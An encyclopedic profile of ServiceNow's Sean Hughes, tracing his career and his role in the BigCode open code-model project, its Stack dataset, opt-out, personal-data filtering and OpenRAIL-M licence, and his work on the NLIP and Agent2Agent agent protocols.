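# Sean Hughes of ServiceNow: career, role in BigCode and case for open AI

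## Career and posts, from De La Rue to ServiceNow

Sean Hughes is a director at ServiceNow, an American business-software company, where he runs collaborations with outside AI researchers. His best-known work is BigCode, an open research project that ServiceNow announced in September 2022 with Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. Hughes helped start the project, which built StarCoder, a family of models that write computer code. He has since served on the board of an industry association for open AI and worked on two standards for communication between AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

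ServiceNow sells a platform on which large organisations handle routine work such as a request for a new laptop, a security alert or a customer's complaint. The software turns each of these into a workflow, a series of steps passed between people and other programs. Fortune (2026) reported that the platform runs 100 billion workflows a year. ServiceNow also sells AI features, which rely heavily on other companies' models. Fortune named Anthropic, Google and NVIDIA as partners, and OpenAI announced in October 2026 that its models would go into more ServiceNow products. ServiceNow adds a proprietary layer on top of its partners' models, which draws on the business data its platform has accumulated. Amit Zavery, a ServiceNow executive, told Fortune that this data "is available only in our platform". Hughes therefore argues for open AI while working for a company that sells a closed product,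 though that product can use open models.

A large language model (LLM) learns from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. A code LLM is trained to complete or write computer code. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learns. An *open-access* model is one whose weights anyone may download, though its licence may rule out some uses. Licences for open-source software, in the strict sense, allow any use. *Open science* is a broader idea, in which researchers publish their data, methods and results so that outsiders can check the work and build on it. A project has *open governance* when outsiders can see its decisions and join the groups that make them. A project can be open in one of these ways but not in others. A company may publish a model's weights without disclosing what went into training them, or publish all its data but make every decision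 in private.

### Before ServiceNow

The fullest account of Hughes's career is a biography on the AI Alliance's *Leadership* page, in a copy from 2 April 2026. IBM, Meta and other members, including ServiceNow, launched the AI Alliance, a consortium for open AI, in December 2023. Hughes was on one of its boards, so the biography is not independent, and its tone is promotional.

According to the biography, Hughes's work in AI began in 2001 at De La Rue, the British banknote printer, which then also made machines for counting and dispensing cash. Hughes designed an expert system for managing the field service of cash machinery. An expert system is an older kind of AI that uses explicit rules instead of learning from examples. Its builders write down what specialists know, usually in the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this", and a separate program works out which rules apply to each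 case. Anyone who can read the rules can see why the system reached its conclusion, which is much harder with the weights of an LLM. Field service means sending technicians to machines on customers' premises, so such a system might, for example, use a fault code from a banknote counter to identify the part that has probably failed and a technician who carries it. The biography doesn't say what De La Rue's rules covered or how widely the company used them.

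Hughes later worked at HP and Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), the business-technology company that split off from HP in November 2015. By the same account, he launched an AI-as-a-service platform there and built its following to 20,000 developers. With AI-as-a-service, the provider runs the models on its own computers, so programmers can use them without building or hosting anything. For example, a programmer can send a speech recording over the internet and get a transcript back.

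Such a platform has little value until outside programmers make products with it. Those programmers, with their companies, tools and shared know-how, form what the industry calls a developer ecosystem, which the platform's owner cultivates through documentation, training, trial access and joint marketing. The figure of 20,000 is a loose measure of success at this. The biography does not name the platform or define a developer, so the count may include people who registered once as well as people who built a business on the service.

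At Intel, Hughes set ecosystem strategy for an AI portfolio that the biography values at US$3.5 billion. A chipmaker's ecosystem is largely software. Programmers write for the chips that their tools support well, so Intel has a reason to court the people who make those tools. The dollar figure doesn't show how much of the portfolio Hughes controlled or what the strategy changed.

Few dates are available. HPE did not exist before November 2015, and the biography puts Intel after HP/HPE and before ServiceNow, so the Intel post must fall between late 2015 and the start of BigCode in 2022. ServiceNow's author page, *Sean Hughes*, also mentions "leadership roles" at HP, HPE and Intel, but gives no dates and omits De La Rue. The page is hardly an independent source, since companies generally write such pages from what the employee supplies. There is no particular reason to doubt the list of employers,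 but the AI Alliance biography is the only source for the achievements and both of the large numbers.

The HPE and Intel posts appear to have been the same kind of job, which was to get people outside the company to build on its technology. At BigCode, outsiders also helped to make the technology itself.

### The post at ServiceNow

Neither ServiceNow nor the AI Alliance gives a date for Hughes's arrival at the company. The earliest evidence is a 2022 paper, the first in the publication list on ServiceNow AI Research's *Sean Hughes*. It covers The Stack, BigCode's public dataset of source code whose licences allow wide reuse. In a late 2024 interview with the AI Alliance, Hughes described being part of the core team that started BigCode and spending two years on it, which fits the project's announcement in September 2022. Hughes had almost certainly joined ServiceNow by then, and may have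 been there for some time.

In the interview Hughes gave his title as AI Ecosystem Director and said his main duty was supporting "open scientific collaboration efforts in the external AI community". He also helped ServiceNow's own researchers publicise their results and open-source their projects, which means publishing code, data or models for others to reuse. Some of this work was unrelated to BigCode. For example, Hughes is one of 39 authors of a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025 on BigDocs, an openly licensed dataset for training models that handle documents and images as well as text.

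A profile titled *Sean Hughes* on the OECD's AI policy website describes Hughes as an "extended member" of ServiceNow's laboratory for large language models, with further responsibilities in outbound product management for the company's generative AI and AI Search products. This adds a commercial side to the job, because outbound product managers prepare sales staff and customers to adopt a product, while inbound product managers work out with engineers what it should do.

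Hughes was promoting open research and helping to sell ServiceNow's AI at the same time, and StarCoder was part of both. He told the AI Alliance that ServiceNow had fine-tuned the StarCoder models, or trained them further for narrower purposes, to make its own models for generating code and workflows and for summarising text. This gives the company a business reason to fund open collaboration. It does not make Hughes's case for openness wrong, but he is an interested party when he says that BigCode brought value to customers.

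Hughes's titles have varied. The OECD profile and the 2024 interview give AI Ecosystem Director. The AI Alliance (2025) shortened this to Ecosystem Director in a June announcement, the later biography has "Director – Open-Science Ecosystem", and a committee list from March 2026 has Director of Open Science. This order suggests that he moved during 2025 from a general ecosystem post to one specifically about open science. ServiceNow's author page does not fit this sequence, because it still had "AI ecosystem director" on 30 August 2026. The page may be out of date, since it repeats the working-group roles that Hughes described in 2024 and omits everything he took on in 2025. Or the newer titles may be new names for the same job, since the duties in the biography, "forging collaborations that turn research into production", are close to the ones he described in the 2024 interview.

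### Roles outside the company

Hughes began his work for the AI Alliance in its working group on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other developers adapt to particular uses. By late 2024 he was co-leading that group and the Alliance's community efforts, and was helping to choose its first core projects. One recently chosen project was GEO-Bench-2, developed by ServiceNow Research and IBM to test models that interpret observations of the Earth. A December 2025 copy of the AI Alliance's *Open Foundation Models and Data* page still lists Hughes as a co-lead, with Christopher Nguyen of the industrial AI company Aitomatic and Anthony Annunziata of IBM. According to the biography, he has also served on the Alliance's steering committee, which oversees its projects, and helped launch the Open Trusted Data Initiative, which aims to help companies comply with the European Union's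 AI Act and similar rules.

On 20 June 2025 the Alliance, by then more than 180 organisations, became two non-profit bodies: a research and education lab with the US tax status of a charity, and an advocacy association with that of a trade body. The association's task is to press governments to support open-source AI and to work on industry standards and good practice. Hughes became a founding board member of the association, alongside Nguyen, the other ordinary member, and the co-chairs, Annunziata and a representative of Meta. The position made Hughes formally an advocate for open AI as well as an organiser, on behalf of companies whose products depend on the outcome.

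The standards work concerns AI agents that were not designed together and so cannot easily exchange work. Companies build their agents with different models and tools. Programmers normally connect software through application programming interfaces, which are fixed lists of the requests a program will accept, and every new pairing needs new code.

The Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP) replaces those fixed lists with a common message format. An agent puts its message, which may contain text, structured data, files or a location, into this format, and the receiving agent translates it into whatever form it uses internally. The same format works for conversations between a person and an agent. Ecma International (2025), the Geneva standards body that also maintains the JavaScript standard, published NLIP on 10 December 2025 as five standards and a technical report. The first standard,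 ECMA-430, defines the message format. Three more specify how to carry messages over existing internet and business-messaging protocols. The last defines three levels of security, with requirements on matters such as authentication and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material that an agent reads.

It is hard to tell how much of this is Hughes's own work. The AI Alliance biography calls him a co-author of the standards and ServiceNow's representative on Ecma Technical Committee 56, which wrote them. ServiceNow's research site lists ServiceNow AI Research's *Ecma TC56 NLIP (Natural Language Interaction Protocol)* under his name alone. Ecma credits the committee and names no individual authors, so "co-author" is the safer description.

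Agent2Agent (A2A) takes a different approach to much the same problem. Each agent publishes an "agent card", a structured description of what it can do and how to reach it, which other agents use to decide where to send tasks. Google launched the protocol in April 2025 and soon gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. ServiceNow calls itself a founding partner in a statement included in Linux Foundation material from the launch, and The Information also reported that the company was on the new steering committee.

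Hughes held ServiceNow's seat on that committee in March 2026, according to a copy of the Agent2Agent project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Governance* from that month. The committee is responsible for all the project's technical oversight. Its eight seats belong to Google, Microsoft, Cisco, Amazon Web Services, Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP and IBM Research, and each company appoints one employee, whom it may remove or replace. Members try to reach consensus, and each has one vote when a vote is needed. Meetings are meant to be open to the public and anyone may contribute code, but in this first phase only the eight appointees can vote.

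The biography calls NLIP the forthcoming "HTTP for AI agents", after the protocol that web browsers use to fetch pages. This looks optimistic, since Ecma's announcement names no company that has adopted NLIP. More than 150 organisations support A2A, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), and it is already in live use. Huawei, for example, uses it between the assistant on its phones and the agents inside apps. IBM's own protocol for agents merged into A2A in August 2025. Through Hughes, ServiceNow had a say in both NLIP and A2A, which now has the wider following.

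### Present position

By the end of spring 2026, Hughes was no longer on the AI Alliance's published list of board members. On 2 April the list included him on the board of the advocacy association. On 13 June it included Annunziata, Nguyen and Jose Plehn, the head of the data company BrightQuery, but not Hughes. By 15 August the Alliance's *Leadership* page had a new name for the body, the AI Alliance Innovation Association, and listed only Annunziata on its board. On 29 November the page listed no one on that board and did not mention Hughes elsewhere. The Alliance gave no reason on these pages for any of the changes.

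The April copy is also weaker evidence than its date suggests. It still described NLIP as forthcoming almost four months after Ecma had published it, so the Alliance must have written the biography between June and December 2025 and not updated it by April. Hughes could have stepped down some time before the Alliance changed the page.

The latest evidence for Hughes's post at ServiceNow is his author page of 30 August 2026, which still had its old text. He probably still worked there in late summer, since companies tend to take down or reword the pages of people who leave, though not always promptly. No report of a departure contradicts this.

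It is less certain that Hughes still holds the Agent2Agent seat. On 17 August 2026 the project moved within the Linux Foundation to the Agentic AI Foundation, a newer body for AI agents. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported that this body also hosts the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI applications to tools and data. The two protocols keep separate steering committees, according to the news site Forkast, so the move did not in itself end anyone's membership. But none of the August announcements lists the members, and March is the last date at which Hughes is known to have held the seat. The charter provides for companies to appoint members during a "startup phase" and for a new way of choosing them 18 months after the project began, unless the committee picks another date. The Linux Foundation launched the project in June 2025, so the default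 date is December 2026.

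## How BigCode began and what Hughes did in it

Before the AI Alliance and the agent protocols, Hughes's main project with outside researchers was BigCode. The idea for it came from a conversation between Harm de Vries, who led the laboratory for large language models at ServiceNow Research, and Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face. According to *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023), de Vries started the conversation in Utrecht. The card, whose first author is Hughes, is BigCode's public account of how it ran the project and what rules it set for its data and models.

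They modelled BigCode on BigScience, a collaboration of hundreds of researchers that Hugging Face had helped to organise from 2021. In July 2022 BigScience finished BLOOM, a multilingual large language model, and published its weights. Leandro von Werra, a Hugging Face engineer who co-led BigCode with de Vries, told VentureBeat that BigCode was the "spiritual successor" of BigScience.

Code LLMs in 2022 were mostly closed. OpenAI sold access to its Codex model but didn't release the weights, and groups that did release weights often kept their training data private. Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022) argued in *The Stack* that this made the models very hard to reproduce, because every new team had to work out the details of data preparation again. BigCode responded by publishing the data and the training code as well as the model.

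The two companies signed a research collaboration agreement that covered preparing and releasing training data, training models, and building a set of tests with help from other scientists. Their first target was a model with 12 billion parameters that would match Codex on two sets of programming problems. One set, HumanEval, has 164 short Python problems, and a model solves a problem when the program it writes passes that problem's tests. By the time of the announcement, they had raised the planned size to 15 billion parameters.

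No published account gives a date for the Utrecht conversation. But ServiceNow was already downloading code in November 2021, ten months before the public announcement, and finished in June 2022. The download is listed in the card as the project's first phase. Either the two companies had been planning BigCode for most of a year, or ServiceNow began collecting code for its own research and later brought the results to the partnership.

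### What each company contributed

ServiceNow collected the data. Its team took a list of 221 million repositories, or project folders, from a public log of activity on the code-sharing site GitHub, and could download 137 million of them. Most of the files were duplicates, leaving about 5.3 billion distinct files totalling 92 terabytes. The team then ran software to detect each repository's licence and built The Stack from the code whose licences allow wide reuse.

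Both companies lent computers, but not as planned. In its 2022 announcement, *BigCode*, ServiceNow AI Research said the 15-billion-parameter model would be trained on ServiceNow's own cluster. In the end, the project trained only SantaCoder, a small trial model, on that cluster, which had 96 graphics chips (GPUs). It trained StarCoder on a Hugging Face cluster with 512 newer GPUs. The general version of StarCoder took about 320,000 GPU-hours, more than twenty times as many as SantaCoder. Hugging Face therefore supplied most of the computing for the project's best-known result. It also hosted the datasets and models, and paid US$39,000 to crowd workers who marked personal information in samples of code.

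Hughes and colleagues estimated that the two companies' staff contributed the equivalent of six full-time employees for the length of the project. They found the volunteers' time harder to estimate, but thought it at least matched the staff's. That minimum averages less than half an hour a week for each of roughly 600 members. The true average may be much higher, and some members clearly did far more than others. Still, BigCode seems to have depended on a small paid team and a fairly small group of active volunteers, with many other members mostly following along.

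For StarCoder, 18 BigCode volunteers looked through sample files with 300 different filename extensions to check that they held ordinary code written by people, and the project dropped 36 of the extensions as a result. For StarCoder2, 15 volunteers helped inspect around 1,000 more extensions.

### How BigCode made decisions

Anyone with a professional research background and some time to give could apply to join BigCode. Members could join any working group on a broad subject, such as law and ethics, or any task force with a narrower job, such as finding personal information in the data. They could also propose a new group and lead it if the steering committee approved. In May 2023 the project's chat system had 7 channels for working groups and 25 for task forces.

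A working group first tried to settle a question among its own members. If it could not, its lead held a further discussion. The steering committee could then add its views and, as a last resort, break a tie. De Vries and von Werra jointly led this committee, with support from a core team. The committee also set the research strategy and publication plans.

The Legal, Ethics, Governance Working Group used real authority when it decided to remove a collection of malicious code that BigCode had identified in its data, and not to release the collection separately. Li, Ben Allal and colleagues (2023) acknowledged in *StarCoder* that security researchers might have found the collection useful, and cited the decision as a case of choosing the more responsible option even though it somewhat limited research.

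By the usual standard of open governance, BigCode did well at the lower levels, where outsiders could join the groups that did the work. ServiceNow had promised to show participants the scientific plan and ask for comments before running expensive experiments, and in November 2022 the team published live charts of its first training runs. The leadership was much less open. Everyone the card names as a leader or core team member worked for ServiceNow or Hugging Face, and the same two companies owned the computers. The card doesn't include the number of disputes that reached the steering committee, so it is hard to judge how often the companies made the final decision.

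### Timeline and membership

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 September 2022 | ServiceNow and Hugging Face announce BigCode |
| 6 October 2022 | First public webinar, on the project's direction |
| 27 October 2022 | BigCode releases The Stack, with 3 terabytes of code in 30 programming languages |
| 1 December 2022 | Version 1.1 of The Stack expands it to 6.4 terabytes and 358 languages |
| 14 December 2022 | Second webinar, on progress so far |
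| 22 December 2022 | BigCode releases SantaCoder |
| 1 February 2023 | Core team members meet the European Parliament's innovation lab |
| 4 May 2023 | BigCode releases StarCoder |
| February 2024 | BigCode releases StarCoder2, with NVIDIA as a third partner |

The card dates the European Parliament meeting to 2022. This must be a misprint, since that date is more than seven months before BigCode was announced and the entry comes after those for December 2022.

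The team used SantaCoder, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, to test its design choices using less compute before the main training run. Surprisingly, training only on repositories with at least five GitHub stars, a common sign of popularity, made the model clearly worse (Ben Allal, Li and colleagues, 2023, *SantaCoder*).

StarCoder then met the project's original goal of matching OpenAI's Codex, as far as anyone could check. On the Python problems in HumanEval, the general version of StarCoder solved about 30% at the first attempt, as did code-cushman-001, a model in OpenAI's commercial service. Outsiders took code-cushman-001 to be Codex, though OpenAI had not made this clear. OpenAI's best model, which was much larger, solved about 47%.

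ServiceNow trained the 3-billion-parameter version of StarCoder2, Hugging Face the 7-billion and NVIDIA the 15-billion. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that the smallest model performed about as well as the original StarCoder, which was five times its size. The largest matched or beat a Meta model with more than twice as many parameters. The 7-billion model did worse than its size would suggest, and the team didn't know why.

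Membership roughly doubled over this period. On 4 May 2023 BigCode had 675 participants in 62 countries, about a third of them in the United States. The participants included 629 members of the research community, and the rest were probably guest experts whom the community invited to particular discussions. Lozhkov and colleagues reported more than 1,100 members in February 2024. Soon afterwards ServiceNow's case study *BigCode, from research to product* put the total above 1,200. These totals count everyone who had joined, whether or not they were working on the project at the time.

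### Hughes's role

Hughes was one of the six original core team members. Two others, Raymond Li and Denis Kocetkov, were also from ServiceNow and worked mainly on training and data. Wolf, Loubna Ben Allal and Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis were from Hugging Face.

Hughes's own area was the Legal, Ethics, Governance Working Group. He co-leads it, according to ServiceNow's author page, *Sean Hughes*, while the OECD profile, *Sean Hughes*, says only that he helps to coordinate it. The group examined which licences permit the use of code for training, how to credit programmers when a model reproduces their work, and how to handle personal information and malicious code. Neither page names the other co-lead, but it is probably Muñoz Ferrandis, because he worked on the same subjects and he and Hughes are both corresponding authors on the Governance Card.

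The best evidence of what Hughes did is a list of contributions at the end of the SantaCoder paper. It credits him with work on the model's licence and on the opt-out process, through which programmers could have their code removed from The Stack. Under the licence, he appears among nine people listed alphabetically by first name, followed by one late addition. Under the opt-out process, he is listed ahead of seven others who are in alphabetical order, which suggests he led that work. He is not listed under data, training or evaluation.

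Hughes was an organiser and a specialist in the project's rules, and the scientists around him built the models. His affiliation is consistent with this, as the BigCode papers list him at "ServiceNow" and de Vries, Li and Kocetkov at "ServiceNow Research".

### Whether Hughes co-founded BigCode

Three sources describe Hughes's role in BigCode slightly differently. According to his AI Alliance biography, he "co-founded BigCode". In late 2024 Hughes told the AI Alliance that he was part of the core team that "started and co-leads" the project. The Governance Card names only de Vries and von Werra as leaders, with the core team in a supporting role.

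Other sources are consistent with the card. ServiceNow (2023) quoted de Vries and von Werra as BigCode's co-leads in its press release for StarCoder and did not mention Hughes. The release for StarCoder2, from ServiceNow and its partners, did the same. Press releases usually quote only a few people, so Hughes's absence proves little by itself. But de Vries and von Werra also presented the project together in February 2024, in *Open and responsible development of Large Language Models for code*, a set of slides for Software Heritage, the archive that supplied most of the code for StarCoder2.

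The card deserves the most weight because it is the most detailed account, it dates from the project's first year, and Hughes could easily have claimed a larger role in it. It supports calling him a founding member of the core team and, with ServiceNow's author page, co-lead of one working group. "Co-founded" is defensible if it means that he was among the small group who got BigCode running, but it could mislead readers into thinking that the idea was his or that he led the whole project. Hughes's own phrase is closer to the card because it credits a team, but "co-leads" blurs the difference between the two leaders and the people who supported them.

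None of these accounts explains how Hughes came to join. The simplest guess is that he already worked with de Vries, since the OECD profile links him to the laboratory de Vries led. His experience at HPE and Intel may also have been useful to a project that needed hundreds of volunteers.

His part in BigCode's public events is equally unclear. The card lists both 2022 webinars but does not name the speakers or the core team members who met the European Parliament's innovation lab.

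### BigCode publications

Hughes is an author of five BigCode works: the papers on The Stack (2022), SantaCoder (2023), StarCoder (2023) and StarCoder2 (2024), and the Governance Card (first published in 2023). He is first author only on the card. StarCoder and StarCoder2 each have dozens of authors, so being listed is little evidence of how much someone contributed. Hughes appears near the end of both lists, next to Wolf and the two project leaders. In machine learning, that position often goes to people who organised or supervised the work.

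ServiceNow AI Research's publication list for Hughes, *Sean Hughes*, has no new BigCode work after StarCoder2. Its 2025 entries are the BigDocs paper and the NLIP standard. This does not show that BigCode itself had stopped. The *Organization* page on BigCode's website describes the steering committee and working groups in the present tense and still has a link for new applicants, but the page is undated, so it is weak evidence of activity in 2025 or 2026.

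## The data and model rules Hughes documented

Hughes's main written work from BigCode is the Governance Card, which he published with eight co-authors in December 2023. Developers often release a model with a model card, a short document on how they trained the model, how well it works and where it fails. A governance card similarly documents a project's decisions. BigCode's includes those on programmers' consent, personal information and the terms of the models' release.

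The card was meant to show the public what choices the project had made and to give later projects something to copy, according to *BigCode: toward open AI governance processes in LLMs for coding*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website. It has had some such use in The Turing Way, an open handbook on research practice, which teaches BigCode's data rules as a case study. The OECD article covers much of the same material as the card, but its text names no author, so it should not count as Hughes's own writing.

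The rules are BigCode's, and Hughes was one of several people who worked on them. BigCode names 13 co-authors of the licence, including a "Sean Hugues", who is surely Hughes.

### One repository's path through the system

A programmer who keeps a small library on GitHub under the MIT licence lets anyone reuse the code as long as they keep the copyright notice.

BigCode first had to find each repository's licence. GitHub's activity log listed one for about a fifth of the downloaded repositories, because their owners had set it on the website. For the others, the team ran a program that searches a repository for licence files and identifies the most likely licence in each. A repository passed only if the most likely licence for every such file was permissive, meaning that it set few conditions on copying and changing the code.

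The team found no licence for more than 80% of repositories and excluded them. It also excluded code under copyleft licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Copyleft advocates had objected strongly to AI training on their code. About a tenth of the data by volume remained. Kocetkov and colleagues acknowledge that they first included code under three weaker copyleft licences by mistake, and they removed it in version 1.1.

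The files of an MIT-licensed library enter The Stack. The library's owner can find this out by typing a GitHub username into BigCode's search page, *Am I in The Stack*, and can then ask for removal. Under the original procedure, the owner filled in a form with the username and an email address. BigCode then invited the owner to a private area on GitHub to post a removal request from that account, which proved that the request was genuine. A project member checked each request by hand.

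BigCode then marked every public repository under that username for removal from the next version of The Stack. It also kept a record of the request so that it would not add the code back later. People who download The Stack must agree to use the latest permitted version, so in principle they also stop using the removed code.

The first nine people to opt out owned 299 repositories between them. Ben Allal and colleagues found that 161 of these, more than half, were already excluded from The Stack because they had no permissive licence, and removed the other 138.

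### Where the opt-out stops working

Removing a repository from The Stack does not remove copies of its code from other repositories in the dataset, and anyone may copy an MIT-licensed library into their own repository. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that better controls are needed. The rule for admitting files makes the problem worse, because a file was included if at least one repository containing it had a permissive licence. A programmer who never chose a permissive licence could therefore find their file in the dataset because someone else had wrongly copied it into an MIT-licensed project.

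The withdrawal process identifies code by the username that owns the repository, so people who contributed to someone else's project cannot withdraw their part. At the start, people could not remove single files or contributions, though Kocetkov and colleagues planned to allow this.

Deleting a library from the dataset doesn't change the weights of a model that has already trained on it. The OECD article concedes that removing specific information from trained weights "remains a technical challenge", and that some programmers who wanted to opt out could not do so while training was under way. BigCode also can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. An opt-out therefore protects code only from future models whose developers use the updated dataset.

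Those updates came much less often than planned. The original plan was a new version every three months, though Kocetkov and colleagues warned that the schedule might change with the number of requests. Version 1.2 removed the code of people who had asked by 9 February 2023, according to The Stack's dataset card. A later copy of the card lists the next cut-off as 29 July 2026, for version 1.3. A programmer who applied in March 2023 therefore waited more than three years to leave the first edition of The Stack, although BigCode processed requests for a separate second edition in between.

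### Who objected and whom BigCode asked

Only 44 people had opted out when the team prepared StarCoder's training data, although the dataset contained millions of repositories. The low number is weak evidence of how many programmers were content, because most had probably never heard of The Stack and so could not have asked to leave it.

The opt-out form asked people for their reasons. Some would have preferred an opt-in system, in which BigCode used code only after its author agreed. Li and colleagues do not record why, but an opt-out system treats silence as consent and leaves programmers to find the dataset and file a request. Others thought it unfair to use their code without payment, or feared legal liability if someone traced a model's faulty output back to them. Some thought their code was too poor to learn from, and some had left personal information in it.

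The main argument for an opt-out is that authors who chose a permissive licence such as MIT have already allowed anyone to copy their code, so an opt-out gives them more control than the licence requires. People disagree about whether this settles the legal question. Some critics argue that a model is a derivative work of its training data and must follow the licence terms, while others think that exceptions such as fair use in American copyright law cover training. An opt-in system would also have produced a far smaller dataset, and perhaps no useful model.

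BigCode also consulted 50 people through interviews and workshops. It approached people at the Alan Turing Institute and The Turing Way, which both have code in The Stack, and held open sessions at Open Data Day 2023 and the Mozilla Festival, an event on internet culture and policy. Most participants felt neutral or positive about the use of their permissively licensed code. All participants liked the search page, and no interviewee wanted to opt out.

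These results are weak evidence of what programmers in general think. The participants came mainly from North America and Europe, and people who attend an event on open data are likely to be more supportive than average of sharing it. Li and colleagues say that future consultations should reach other regions. The more useful finding may be that people who did not want their code removed from the dataset still valued knowing it was included.

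### Filtering personal information

Public code contains a lot of private material. Programmers leave their names and email addresses in comments, and sometimes commit passwords or access keys by accident. A model trained on this code may memorise these details and repeat them to strangers.

Before training StarCoder, BigCode trained a smaller model to find and mask such items. To create examples for the smaller model, it paid 1,399 crowd workers in 35 countries to mark these items in 12,000 code samples of about 50 lines each, in 31 programming languages. More than half of the samples came from a search for files likely to contain rare items such as keys. Workers earned US$7.30 an hour, and BigCode recruited only in countries where this bought at least as much as $16.50, the highest state minimum wage, would buy in the United States.

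The workers marked 22,950 items. The team then measured the detector by its F1 score, which combines two proportions. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are private. Recall is the share of private items that the detector flags. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A detector that flags everything has perfect recall but very low precision, so its F1 is low as well.

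The OECD article gives the detector an overall F1 score of 90%. That score makes the detector look better than it is, because it did best on the most common items and worst on some of the most dangerous.

| Type of item | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| Internet (IP) addresses | 90% | 94% | 92% |
| Names | 86% | 97% | 92% |
| Passwords | 71% | 96% | 82% |
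| Keys | 62% | 81% | 70% |
| Usernames | 52% | 75% | 61% |

The detector missed about one key in five, probably because the workers had found only 308 examples. A leaked key can give a stranger access to a paid service or a private database, while authors had included many of the email addresses so that people could contact them. The detector was still much better than the older method of searching for fixed patterns, in which fewer than 4% of the supposed keys were real. It did so poorly on usernames that the team left them out of the filter for code files.

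The filter probably also removed many authors' names from the licence headers in StarCoder's training data. Authors often put their names in these headers, at the top of a file, so that others will credit them. The workers marked these names separately, but the detector could not reliably tell them apart from other names, so the team stopped making the distinction.

### Tracing the model's output

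Code LLMs sometimes reproduce training code nearly word for word. A user who publishes the result without credit may break the original licence without knowing it. BigCode built a two-step search tool to detect such copying.

The first is a quick check against a Bloom filter, a compressed record in which the team stored every 50-character string from the training data. The filter shows almost instantly whether a string is definitely absent or probably present, and it takes up only about 3% as much space as the data. If there is a match, the user can use a full search index, which ranks training files by how many short runs of characters they share with the output. The user can then find the original file, its repository and its licence.

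The fingerprint check can give false alarms and only works on passages that are long enough. Neither step separates distinctive work from boilerplate that thousands of programmers have written independently. The tool does not add credit automatically, so its benefit depends on how many users run the search, read the licence and comply with it.

### The OpenRAIL-M licence

BigCode released StarCoder under OpenRAIL-M, a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share the model, and sell products based on it, without paying, but forbids certain uses. For example, users may not generate malware or publish the model's output without making clear that a machine produced it. BigCode added the malware ban to an earlier licence from BigScience because a code model is an obvious tool for writing malware.

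The restrictions pass from one user to the next. A company that turns StarCoder into a coding assistant must include the same or similar restrictions in its own terms of service and supply documentation at least as good as the original. A separate model trained on text that StarCoder generated counts as a modification, so the restrictions apply to it too.

Enforcement is much weaker. OpenRAIL-M is a contract that includes copyright and patent licences, and contracts are generally enforceable only by the parties to them. The licensor could act against someone who accepted the terms, and a company could act against its own customers, but a person harmed by malware written with StarCoder would normally have to rely on other laws. A company that hosts the model can cut off a customer's access, but the model cannot block a forbidden use on a user's own computer. Li and colleagues call the restrictions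 "enforceable", which is fair legally, but somebody would first have to discover the misuse and consider it worth a lawsuit.

Because of these restrictions, the licence does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, which most of the software industry uses. BigCode says so in its guide to the licence. It put the source code for its models under Apache 2.0, an ordinary open-source licence, and kept the restrictions for the models. The OECD lists OpenRAIL-M in its *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, but it does not vet the entries, so the listing is not an endorsement.

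### Two errors in the card

Hughes and colleagues write in the card that BigCode kept only code whose licences have no attribution clause, which would require users to credit the author. But the terms of use in the same card require users of The Stack to honour attribution clauses. The list of accepted licences in the paper by Kocetkov and colleagues shows that the terms of use are right.

The list begins with MIT and Apache 2.0, which both require people to keep copyright notices. They were also the most frequently detected licences in the whole collection, found in 13.2 million and 3.7 million repositories. The list also includes several Creative Commons attribution licences and BSD-3-Clause-Attribution. Most of The Stack therefore probably requires some form of attribution. The card's error here is the more serious of the two, because a reader who trusted the card might conclude that code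 copied by the model never needs a credit.

One contributor to a discussion called *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*, on the forum of the Linux-based operating system NixOS, wrote that they accepted the MIT licence for shared work because it requires a copyright notice. The contributor thought that datasets such as The Stack did not sufficiently uphold that requirement. The Stack keeps the notices inside each file, but a model's output lacks them unless the model happens to reproduce them.

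The card's other error is in the arithmetic for SantaCoder's carbon emissions. Training used 4,285 kilowatt-hours of electricity, at 0.029 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. The authors say that they also allowed for the data centre's overheads, such as cooling, by multiplying by 1.2. Their total of 124 kg leaves this out:

4,285 × 0.029 = 124 kg

4,285 × 0.029 × 1.2 = 149 kg

The total for StarCoder's general version, about 16.7 tonnes, includes the factor, so this looks like a slip. The difference is only 25 kg, but the OECD article repeats the wrong figure.

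### The Stack v2 and later work

The second edition relaxed the licence rule to admit files with no licence as well as permissively licensed ones, but it still excluded files under copyleft or commercial licences. Lozhkov and colleagues checked licences file by file, which is more precise than judging a whole repository.

Including unlicensed code is hard to reconcile with BigCode's original reasoning. In the first edition, BigCode treated permissive licences as a first step towards giving developers control, since those developers had at least agreed to reuse. Copyright law normally reserves the rights in unlicensed code to its author. Lozhkov and colleagues excluded copyleft code partly because they were unsure how its developers felt about training, but they knew no more about what developers of unlicensed code wanted. The opt-out became the only safeguard for developers who had not licensed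 their code.

BigCode announced the new training run on the social network X, updated its search page and accepted removal requests until 20 November 2023. It then removed 1,561 repositories belonging to 91 users and organisations. The removal process covered source code and discussions on GitHub, but not the software documentation that the team had collected from websites.

*From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications*, a 2025 survey of code models, calls The Stack the most influential resource for training them and describes its opt-out as a "crucial governance mechanism". It wrongly credits the second edition with introducing the opt-out, which dates from 2022. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) is more cautious about licences. It describes taking the version of the data that BigCode used for StarCoder2 and filtering it again to keep only selected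 licences.

Publishing the data has also let outsiders test the rules. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember* (2025) studies attacks that try to extract training data from a model. It uses StarCoder2 partly because the model's output can be compared with all of its training data. *Cracks in The Stack* (2025) examines security holes and licensing risks in training data. Both kinds of check are harder when a developer keeps a model's training data private.

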